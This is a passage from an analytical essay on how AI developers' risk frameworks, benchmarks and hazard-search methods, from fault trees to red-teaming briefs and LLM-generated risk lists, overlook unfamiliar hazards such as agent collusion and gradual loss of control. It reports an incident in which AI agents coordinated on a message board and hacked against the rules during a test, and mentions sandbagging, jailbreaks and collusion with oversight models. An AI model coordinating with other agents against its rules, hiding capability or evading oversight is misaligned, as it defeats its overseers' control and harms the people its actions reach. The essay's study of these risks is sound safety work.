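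OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but removed it from its framework in April 2025, leaving it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a very similar hazard to its own framework. These opposite decisions suggest that the companies' lists don't simply record the most important risks. Google DeepMind may have added the hazard because the Code had named harmful manipulation two months earlier.

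A developer can also add a hazard in a narrower form than critics had in mind. Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, so its threshold concerns people who use a persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. This threshold would not cover assistants that slowly change what millions of users believe without anyone intending it. The framework names structural risks, but only as one of several ways a model that is good at AI research might lead to severe harm.

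Anthropic's threshold for automated research narrows in a similar way. It covers AI that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, and so rapidly upset the global balance of power. This is a structural risk on almost any definition. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, where it thinks models are likely to be strong and progress is easier to assess. It also warns that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A developer can measure both, but would learn little from either about the balance of power between states.

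In the same policy, Anthropic uses a structural risk to justify changing its commitments, but does not track that risk or set a threshold for it getting worse. Anthropic says it no longer promises to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is close to the race described in the previous section.

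Anthropic says that the policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it gives most priority. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of outside notes, Anthropic also assessed cyber and autonomy risks for its model Claude Mythos Preview, although neither has its own threshold in the current policy. Both are familiar hazards, so assessing risks beyond the published list does not necessarily mean looking for new ones.

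Of the three companies, Google DeepMind comes closest to describing an open-ended search. It says it considers "a wide range of risks", using its own taxonomies, staff expertise and outside research, and continues to look for further domains. But it doesn't give a timetable, explain how it decides when a new domain qualifies, or describe the candidates it has rejected.

OpenAI places risks in research categories while its staff develop ways to assess them. These categories include long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests), self-replication and undermining safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score for coverage largely because it divides autonomy into so many categories, although OpenAI defines these areas as not yet meeting its criteria for tracking. None of the tracked or research categories is about what a group of agents can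 do together.

This omission mattered in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this finding and the Hugging Face incident as separate reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. The framework had a category, a threshold and a warning process for the cyber finding, but none of these for agents that coordinated against the rules.

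*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary on the 2025 version, notes that cyber is the only category in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. The framework could therefore cover a case like Hugging Face because of the agents' hacking ability, but not because they had organised themselves. OpenAI did report the coordination in detail, so developers can disclose a hazard that is missing from their lists.

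### What public benchmarks measure

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well popular benchmarks match the Code's lists of 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine tendencies, such as hallucinating (presenting false information as fact). They reviewed the benchmarks that five large developers reported using and chose five with questions that seemed relevant. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether it matched the lists better. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total.

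Experts labelled 597 questions by hand with the capabilities and tendencies each one tested. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Each question could receive several labels.

| What the questions test | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
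| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
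| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Miscoordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The last column gives each benchmark equal weight, because the largest has 115,700 questions and the smallest has 790. For hallucination, the share ranges from 7% of BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, to 93% of TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to provoke false answers. The average across the six benchmarks is 61.6%. Prandi and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but the figures match their counts only as shares of all questions. The shares add up to more than 100% because many questions have several labels.

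The hallucination figure overstates how much attention the problem receives. Over 80% of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They are included because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, even if the model simply didn't know the answer. The 738 questions from TruthfulQA are a much better test of hallucination. The figure therefore shows mainly that benchmarks contain many factual questions.

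Some of the other labels look doubtful. Almost all the questions labelled as harmful use of capabilities come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. The model gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions, the hallucination label to 1,852 and the unreliability label to 1,855. It probably attached the same three labels to most of the exam, whether or not the questions revealed anything about harmful behaviour.

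The validation also provides little evidence about rare categories. The model agreed well with the experts overall, but if its counts are right, a sample of 597 would contain on average only about 0.1 questions on offensive cyber capabilities, so the experts could hardly have checked how well it recognised them. Still, the main finding would hold even if the model had missed nine out of ten cyber questions, because the true number would then be about 310, or 0.16% of the collection.

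The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. Prandi and colleagues left out dedicated tests of dangerous capabilities, including tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that their own review showed OpenAI and Anthropic had used. They also left out evaluations, many of them confidential, by specialist organisations such as METR. Exam questions are a poor way to find out whether a model would evade oversight, because the model needs to be able to act while it is supposed to be monitored. A result of zero from six sets of questions was therefore almost inevitable.

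Prandi and colleagues reply that they wanted to examine what developers publicly use as evidence, and that confidential tests do little for public accountability. This reasonably defends their claim that public benchmarks alone cannot demonstrate compliance with the Code, but it does not support their stronger suggestion that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities. The frameworks show that developers test for weapons and cyber capabilities, and the Hugging Face incident happened during such a test.

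The zeros for collusion and miscoordination are harder to dismiss than the gap for cyber offence, which dedicated tests might fill because all three frameworks, or the assessments under them, address that risk. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for harmful interaction between AI systems. Developers could at least start from existing experiments on it, including the driving simulations and the shared-resource benchmark described earlier.

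Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels to estimate how well the benchmarks cover the four main risks that the Code names. Coverage was 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the labels, since the Code gives no official mapping. The manipulation figure is so high because they counted every hallucination and bias question towards it, though only 642 questions directly concern persuasion or deception.

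Even the small numbers overstate coverage. Of the 844 questions about loss of control, 813 are labeled as misalignment, and most of those ask about ethical theories. Correct answers to them don't rule out misalignment, since a model that can describe utilitarianism may still deceive its operators.

### Gaps in wider safety testing

Similar gaps existed before the Code. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected every safety evaluation of such systems that they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Their collection was broader than that of *Bench-2-CoP* because it included experiments with users and attempts to make systems misbehave as well as sets of questions. They sorted the evaluations into six areas of harm and by whether each examined the AI system itself, people's interaction with it, or its effects on wider systems such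 as the economy.

The difference is easiest to see with misinformation. Testers can measure how often a model makes factual errors, which tests the system. They can also run an experiment to see whether readers believe those errors, and study whether trust in the media falls when many people use the model. A model's error rate alone cannot show whether public trust will fall, because that also depends on whether other institutions check facts and whether people listen to them.

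Most of the evaluations tested only the AI system, and few examined people's interaction with it or its effects on society. Structural and gradual risks would show up mainly in studies of society, so existing tests would have given a team little help in finding them. Weidinger and colleagues think developers' announcements contributed to this imbalance, because the evaluations that companies publish with large new systems concentrate on capabilities.

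Coverage was uneven across the areas of harm, too. There were few or no evaluations for leaks of private or hazardous information, loss of human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Harmful stereotypes and misrepresentation had 83 evaluations, but 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation, and many other forms of discrimination received little attention. Three-quarters of all evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video. Much of a familiar hazard can remain unexamined even when it has many tests. The same problem appears in *Bench-2-CoP*, where BBQ alone supplies 96% of the bias questions.

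For their survey, Weidinger and colleagues relied on what they and their reviewers knew, and they excluded methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, so an empty category may mean that a suitable method existed in economics or sociology but had not yet been used there. They worked at Google DeepMind and were advocating a broader approach to testing, which gave them some interest in finding gaps. The survey is also three years old, and *Bench-2-CoP* cannot update this part because it examined only sets of questions.

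### Familiar to whom?

Frameworks and benchmarks give almost opposite pictures of which hazards are familiar. Most frameworks track weapons and cyber offence, but only 48 of the 194,955 benchmark questions cover them. Hallucination and bias dominate the benchmarks, yet Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI track neither as a severe risk. Model documentation on Hugging Face differs from both, emphasising technical limitations, safety and bias.

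Frameworks and benchmarks cover different risks partly because they have different purposes. Companies write frameworks about catastrophes they hope to prevent, while benchmarks grew out of failures researchers had already seen. Prandi and colleagues suggest that bias and misinformation attracted attention long before highly autonomous models existed. The companies and the researchers can both be right about their own subjects. Hallucination can be common without being catastrophic, and a weapons expert has no particular reason to write questions about gender stereotypes.

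This makes it hard to argue that developers and researchers all drift towards one fixed set of hazards. If drift occurs, each group probably returns to the hazards for which it already has tests, experts and examples. A team that starts from a company framework would then find different "obvious" risks from a team that starts from public benchmarks, even if both examined the same model.

It also suggests an easy check. A developer could ask someone who works on bias or misinformation to review a search led by weapons and cyber specialists, and vice versa. This would help catch hazards that one group knows and the other forgets, but it would help much less with hazards that neither group covers, such as collusion between AI systems or a gradual loss of human influence.

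## How search methods lead back to known hazards

A team can look for any hazard and still return to the ones it already knows. Psychologists have studied why since the 1970s, and engineers have argued for almost as long about what their own techniques miss. Few studies have tested the idea on AI risk work, so much of the argument depends on assuming that AI safety teams think like the students, mechanics and engineers in older research.

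### What comes to mind first

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) explains that this shortcut is often sensible, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event memorable, such as a recent disaster or a frightening film.

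In one set of studies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occurred in the United States. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common. But they thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, which killed 15 times as many, and that homicide killed about as many as stroke, which killed 11 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate less dramatic ones that kill one person at a time. They were also overconfident, and were right only 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes.

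In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues reported that people could not correct for these influences even when told to avoid them. If safety teams are similar, they will think of a vivid attack sooner than a slow loss of human influence, even when told to keep an open mind.

Availability can also make a familiar hazard look more likely than it is. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) drew public attention to a remote risk that newly created organisms might escape. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Years of discussion about AI-designed pathogens could have had a similar effect on AI developers. This would be a reason to check the estimates, but it would not show that the danger is small.

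Anchoring is a related habit, in which people start from a number or example and adjust too little from it. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. Between 20% and 50% of the right answers fell outside those ranges, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman attributed to anchoring. Experience can have a similar effect. The geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they needed to worry about, and had trouble imagining floods that had never happened.

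Participants in a risk workshop that opens with three sample hazards may likewise suggest variations on those three. This is an inference, because the anchoring experiments tested numerical estimates rather than lists of hazards.

### The fault-tree experiment

A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

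In one experiment, college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group's tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone was told that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities. Each student then divided 100 failed starts among the branches in their tree.

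| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

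The last row is calculated as if the full-tree group's answers were correct. That group attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who didn't see those branches should have moved all 39 points to "all other problems", raising that category from 7.8% to 46.8%. They moved about six points there and spread the rest over the battery, fuel system and engine.

A second experiment gave the same result. According to Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If this carries over to AI, a team with an incomplete risk list would overlook the missing hazards and judge the whole system safer than it is.

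The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that conclusion suggests. With the first pruned tree, they gave "all other problems" 21.5% when it should have been 44.1%. They had moved about 41% of the missing share to that category, compared with 16% for the students. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference could be partly chance.

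*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) later reported that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely for the missing branches. This is only partly reassuring for AI developers, because a virologist's knowledge should help with gaps in a list of biological risks, but there is no reason to expect it to help with economic ones.

Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the effect. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three:

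- **Availability:** people cannot think of the missing causes.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure where a cause belongs, so they put a corroded wire under "battery" when the designer meant it to go under "ignition".
- **Credibility:** people trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad problem and that any ambiguity designers had failed to remove made it worse. Credibility explained none of the effect. So a note saying that a risk list is incomplete can warn readers not to trust it too much, but it doesn't help them think of what is missing. The students in the original experiment had such a note in their instructions.

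People may also start by dividing their points fairly evenly among the branches they see, and then adjust too little. If so, a taxonomy with six headings for misuse and one for effects on society would draw attention to misuse before anyone had considered the evidence.

Asking people to search harder can backfire. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who had to produce many further reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than those who had to produce a few. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few remained. People who knew little about the subject relied on this feeling, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they had recalled. A form with twenty blank rows for "other risks" could therefore leave an inexperienced team more confident that its list was complete.

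Safety engineers disagree about how far these results apply to their work. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread, Squair (2014) defended their relevance to safety cases. He noted that the psychologists chose fault trees because a major study of nuclear reactor safety had relied on them. Patrick Graydon objected that the experimenters had given people a tree to use in another task and never asked anyone to check it sceptically, as a regulator would check a safety case.

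Squair replied with a 2006 review of three published safety cases, all of which omitted relevant evidence. In one, for an underground repository, experts had chosen which scenarios to analyse and left no evidence of which ones they had rejected. The review shows that omissions can survive until publication, but not that diagrams caused them. Graydon's objection still applies to the experiment, and it suggests that an AI team should do better if someone is assigned specifically to look for missing branches.

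The fault-tree results fit Koessler and Schuett's warning that a taxonomy can convey a false sense of completeness. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the warning was about taxonomies that lack empirical data. A mechanic can check a fault tree against thousands of cars that failed to start, but a developer has no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Engineering techniques on one example

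Engineers supplement memory with techniques that take a team through a system in a fixed order so that the team doesn't skip anything. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten popular techniques from fields such as finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They concluded that these would certainly not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, but that learning from them is a straightforward step that companies should not skip.

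Three of the techniques that Ziosi and colleagues describe are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that reads stock levels, forecasts demand and orders medicines from a wholesaler, up to a spending limit. Forty hospitals use the same agent and wholesaler. In a normal week, each hospital needs 25 boxes of an antibiotic, and the wholesaler has exactly 1,000.

**Hazard and operability study (HAZOP).** The team takes each parameter of the system and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find departures from what the designers intended. For the size of a drug order, "no" means the hospital runs out, "less" means doctors must ration the drug, and "more" means boxes expire on the shelf. The method is thorough for the parameters that somebody has named, but the team would probably miss a hazard such as pharmacists forgetting how to order medicines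 by hand unless it had listed their skill as a parameter. The related Structured What-If Technique combines looser guide words such as "timing" with "what if" questions, and it also depends on what the participants think to ask.

In **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, the team divides the system into parts and asks how each could fail, why, with what effects, and what would limit the damage. For example, the forecasting software might overestimate demand because it counts some patients twice, and the spending limit would contain the error. FMEA is good at finding weak components, but every entry it produces describes a component failure.

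To make a **fishbone diagram**, a team writes an event at the head of the fish, such as "the hospital runs out of antibiotics", and works backwards to possible causes, which form the bones. The causes might include wrong stock data, a software fault, an absent pharmacist or a shortage at the wholesaler. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett consider this useful when there is a lot of uncertainty, because a team can start from a harmful outcome without knowing what might cause it. But somebody has to choose the outcome, and a team that chooses "a terrorist builds a biological weapon" will need another diagram to find the causes of any other outcome.

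Suppose one delivery arrives late, and every agent sensibly adds 20% to its next order. Each hospital asks for 30 boxes instead of 25, so the orders add up to 1,200. The wholesaler fills them first come, first served. The first 33 hospitals get all 30 boxes, the next gets ten, and the last six get nothing, even though there was enough for every hospital to get 25. The agents at the hospitals that went short order more the following week.

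None of the three techniques would easily reveal this. The HAZOP team considered the guide word "more", but only for one hospital, where five extra boxes do no harm. The FMEA team had nothing to enter because every part worked as intended. The fishbone team listed a shortage at the wholesaler as a cause, but the hospitals' own orders had produced it. A fishbone diagram runs only from cause to event, so it cannot show an effect that feeds back into its cause.

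Koessler and Schuett caution that the fishbone diagram is poorly suited to non-linear interactions such as competitive dynamics. When developers race to release models, one developer's cut in testing prompts a competitor to cut testing too, which leads to further cuts. A team could draw "pressure from competitors" as one bone, but the diagram would not show how each cut adds to that pressure.

These techniques can reveal interactions, but their results depend on the boundary and parameters that people choose before they begin. If the team had treated all forty hospitals and the wholesaler as one system, applying "more" to the total order would have exposed the shortage. A company that sells the ordering agent has little reason to choose this wider boundary, and it probably can't see the wholesaler's stock.

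Examining parts separately is also more practical. Testing 40 agents one at a time takes 40 tests, testing every pair takes 780, and testing every possible group would take more than a trillion. Analysts therefore have to choose which combinations to try, and they will naturally choose the ones they already suspect.

Similar gaps appeared in older industries. *Facts vs. Fears* lists several ways experts overlook routes to disaster, and four of them resemble the AI risks that critics say developers neglect. The last column of the table adds the comparison with AI.

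| What experts overlooked | Example that Slovic and colleagues give | Similar AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| How a system behaves as a whole | Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls | Failures that arise between agents |
| Slow, cumulative effects | People had long recognised accidents to coal miners, but were slow to discover the effects of acid rain | Gradual loss of control |
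| People's response to a safety measure | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, so floods became rarer but average yearly losses grew | Structural risk |
| One cause that disables several "independent" safeguards | A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | Many copies of one model that fail together |

Slovic and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate overconfidence, so the list doesn't show how often experts made such mistakes or how often their methods worked. The cases do suggest that the difficulty is older than AI and has little to do with AI companies in particular.

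### Red-teaming briefs and blank forms

Red-teaming can also lead back to known hazards. Testers interact with a real system that can surprise them, but someone usually tells them what to look for. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (2026), Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia write that automated red-teaming is very good at finding technical exploits, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). However, it depends on threat models that people define in advance, and it often fails to anticipate harms that arise from complicated relations between the people involved.

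Suppose a brief for testing a companion chatbot covers weapons, hacking and self-harm. Testers write prompts for each category, and a grader marks any reply that falls into one. In one conversation, the chatbot gently encourages a lonely user to stay in and talk instead of seeing friends. The reply fits none of the three categories, so the grader passes it. The final report would accurately state that the testers found no problem in any category.

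Zhou and colleagues make their point about red-teaming while reviewing earlier research, and their own experiments do not test it. The point also doesn't apply to every exercise, since Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022. People can notice things that no brief mentions, as OpenAI's staff did when they came across the agents' message board in May 2026. What happens next depends on whether anyone is responsible for findings that fit no category.

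Removing the categories is not enough either. Many developers who publish models on Hugging Face start from a documentation template with a section for describing risks in their own words. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 documents with a risk section, but in 52,983 of them (83%) the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. Of all the risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others, leaving only 2,672 with unique content.

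This is some of the best evidence on what developers write in response to an open question, although they are a very mixed group. Many are hobbyists or had only slightly adapted someone else's model, and nobody required them to answer. A large company that has to report to a regulator would presumably take more care. But the duplicates show that the easiest way to fill in a risk section is to copy an earlier one, along with its categories and omissions.

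### Incident databases as a starting point

A search that starts from past harms should depend less on imagination, but incident databases favour harms that attract attention. The AI Incident Database, which Rao and colleagues used, was based on 4,406 media reports in January 2025, so most of its incidents were recorded only after a journalist took an interest in them.

In a 1979 study, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic examined how two American newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, covered 41 causes of death in alternate months for a year. The Oregon paper reported 278 deaths from homicide and 111 from all diseases, although diseases killed about 92 times as many people nationwide as homicide did. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes, which killed almost 400 times as many people as tornadoes did. An incident database built from that paper's reports would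 have made homicide look like a greater threat than disease.

Checking a second newspaper would not have revealed how misleading the first was, because the numbers of deaths that the two papers reported for each cause had a correlation of 0.97. Their coverage also closely matched what the public believed. Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers may influence people's fears but may also write about what people already fear.

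Coverage of AI may not be as distorted, but nobody has a count of all AI harms to check it against, whereas Combs and Slovic had public health statistics. This makes it difficult to use the database to judge whether developers or researchers have the right priorities. Rao and colleagues found that the technical problems developers emphasise accounted for over half of recorded incidents, while the social and governance risks researchers emphasise accounted for fewer than 15%. Researchers may exaggerate these risks, but gradual harms seldom enter such a database, so the share would be low even if the researchers were right.

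Sorting the incidents can also make them look more familiar. Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to assign each incident to a category in two existing taxonomies. On a collection that people had already sorted into seven categories, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. One mismatch was an entry about anonymous actors who build up resources online, with the unknown inventor of Bitcoin as the example. The model put it under malicious use, and the human coders put it under AI system safety and failures. Both choices are defensible, but a team that looked only at the category totals would not learn that the entry was about anonymous wealth.

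### Risk lists written by language models

Researchers have built tools such as Farsight, ExploreGen and AHA! that use language models to suggest risks. A model can produce a long list in seconds. But according to the research that Zhou and colleagues review, the ideas become more numerous and less varied. When people ask for "AI risks", models often return general concerns such as privacy and bias and miss subtler harms that are specific to one use. We would expect this from a system that learns from existing text, where some risks appear far more often than others.

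The choice of text also affects which hazards a search finds. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) adapted language models to generate possible negative impacts with the help of news coverage. This gives the models many concrete cases, but probably also some of the newspapers' preferences. The researchers warn that people who treat the output as covering every plausible scenario may think less critically and anticipate fewer harms themselves.

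Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of generating such lists, using companion chatbots as their case. They first held workshops in which 45 AI practitioners started from a blank page and listed 244 risks, which served as a reference. They then tested lists from a single language model, from groups of AI agents, and from their own tool.

Their tool works in three steps:

1. It begins with a set of roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A language model playing each role suggests other people whom the chatbot affects or who can influence it, and the process repeats until no new roles appear or it reaches a set number of rounds.
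2. The tool connects the simulated people in a network, and they discuss possible risks. The best results came from a "small-world" network, in which close-knit groups have a few links to one another.
3. It gives priority to risks raised by those who connect otherwise separate groups.

On a five-point scale, the risks from this tool scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model and 0.5 points higher than those from other groups of agents. They were no less plausible or severe. So a generic list does not show that a language model can't suggest anything else. What it suggests depends heavily on how people question it, and a single direct request seems to work poorly.

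A second experiment comes close to directly testing whether people inherit the categories they start from. Zhou and colleagues divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams. Some teams received a report based on the practitioners' risks, and the others one based on the tool's risks. All the teams then used a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people write down the consequences of a starting point, then the consequences of those consequences. Teams that started from the tool's risks found more risks overall and more systemic risks in particular.

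The practitioners' list may have limited the first group, or the tool's list may have given the second group ideas to extend. Either way, the starting list affected what people found. The practitioners had begun with a blank page, but teams that built on their work found fewer systemic risks, so starting without a list was not enough to produce a wide-ranging one.

The findings warrant caution because only eleven teams took part, the researchers were testing their own invention, and a longer list of risks doesn't necessarily contain more important ones. The study also concerned companion chatbots, so it doesn't show that a team of weapons specialists at a large developer would respond the same way to a different starting list.

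The tool also depends on simulated people, who may be less varied than real ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared probability estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts, using a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the paper notes that they may have varied less between personas than real experts' estimates do. Some were also odd. In some cases, the simulated experts estimated that AI would give attackers less extra help with a harder task than with an easier one, while the human experts estimated the opposite. The studyFocused on probabilities rather than lists of risks, but a simulated nurse, regulator and teacher who all come from one model may also differ less than real people would. Zhou and colleagues present their tool as preparation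 for talking to affected communities, not a replacement for it.

Using a language model to identify hazards adds hazards that the search can easily miss. Engineers have begun to use these models for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that works from unacceptable losses to the hazards and unsafe control actions that could lead to them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that such an analysis always examines the target, such as an aircraft or an infusion pump, and never the language model that helps produce the analysis.

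The researchers therefore applied STPA to this kind of tool and found that it might email a report with unresolved errors or fail to log a request to the model. Someone could also steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the target. An engineer who relied on the resulting list would then check the aircraft only for the hazards that the model could find from the altered description.

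## How the demand for measurement screens risks out

A team can find an unfamiliar hazard and still see nothing come of it, because the developer then has to decide whether to track it. Developers usually tie that decision to measurement, and critics argue that this removes any hazard that nobody knows how to test for. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer promises to act, for example by adding safeguards, when a model crosses a capability threshold.
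2. To know that a model has crossed it, the developer needs a test.
3. People have built good tests for some hazards and not for others.
4. Hazards without tests therefore stay off the list, however large they are.

Developers mostly act on thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) organises its framework around "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added another type of level in some domains. But a threshold doesn't always need a scored test, since a panel of experts could also judge whether a model has crossed it.

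The conclusion also depends on how developers combine their criteria. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and can be tested for, while another has a 1% chance of killing a million but has no good test. A developer that weighs size against ease of testing might still track the larger hazard. A developer that requires every hazard to be both severe and testable could drop it and track the smaller one. OpenAI and Meta use this stricter kind of rule.

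### Five criteria applied to three hazards

In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) required that a risk be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI drew on these criteria and added that a risk must be measurable. Meta had already come close to requiring this, because it counts a risk as plausible only if its staff can define a threat scenario that they can simulate.

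Neither company has published a verdict on agent collusion or gradual loss of control. The table shows how OpenAI's definitions apply to both risks and to biological weapons, the best-studied part of CBRN uplift.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons uplift | Collusion between agents | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway to severe harm | Met | Met for a coordinated attack, doubtful for price-fixing | Disputed |
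| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Met, with proxies | Not met | Not met |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Met | Possible for an attack, unlikely for price-fixing | Met only if people suffer material hardship |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Met for novices | Probably met for an attack, not for price-fixing | Met |
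| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Met | Met for an attack, not for price-fixing | Met if the loss is irreversible |

Biological weapons fit OpenAI's criteria well. Its experts divide the process into five stages, from the first idea to release, and test how much a model helps at each. A pandemic would take months to spread, so the harm wouldn't be instantaneous, but OpenAI expects that society would have few safeguards against the worst kind of new agent.

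The other CBRN hazards fit this pattern less well. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons off the tracked list, partly because of physical barriers such as access to fissile material, and partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. So the demand for measurement can also screen out a hazard that is familiar and extremely severe.

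Agent collusion fails OpenAI's criteria for different reasons depending on its form. Price-fixing by software is not net new by OpenAI's baseline, because German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software in 2017. A regulator could also stop it, and the €300 million loss in the earlier petrol example is hundreds of times too small to qualify. Price-fixing would therefore stay off the list even if OpenAI had a perfect test for it.

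A coordinated attack like the one on Hugging Face, but on a more critical target, could meet every criterion except measurability. The result of a test would depend on how many agents took part, which models they ran on and whose agents they met. OpenAI lists "colluding with oversight models" under one of its research categories, but that means collusion between a model and the AI that monitors it. It doesn't cover hundreds of agents that divide an attack among themselves.

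Gradual loss of control fails the measurability criterion most clearly. A developer can test whether a model can do an accountant's job, but not whether voters will keep their influence once firms have replaced their accountants. Even if this risk could be measured, it might not meet the severity criterion. OpenAI counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage, so relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but lose influence, might not count as harm.

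The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes fewer slow risks than it seems to, because a slow harm qualifies if nobody can undo it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes similar features in the risks that frameworks cover, but refers to effects that are instantaneous or potentially irreversible "once triggered", and gradual loss of control has no obvious trigger. The Forum also presents threat modelling as a way to work out how threat actors might use AI to cause harm, but this risk has no threat actor.

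If OpenAI dropped the measurability criterion, it could add coordinated attacks by agents to its list. Price-fixing still would not meet the definition of severe harm, and gradual loss of control would meet it only in its harsher form. The gaps in developers' lists therefore come partly from the demand for measurement and partly from the definition of severe harm.

A developer can also exclude a hazard without saying which criterion it fails, as OpenAI did with persuasion. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria", and explained that many of them need solutions at the level of society, which isn't one of the five criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that a risk may need a response from society without excusing OpenAI from addressing it. He also pointed out that the first version of the framework had a critical threshold for persuasion,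 so the company had once described the level it feared. It may still have had no reliable way to tell when a model reached that level.

### Whether the criteria still stand

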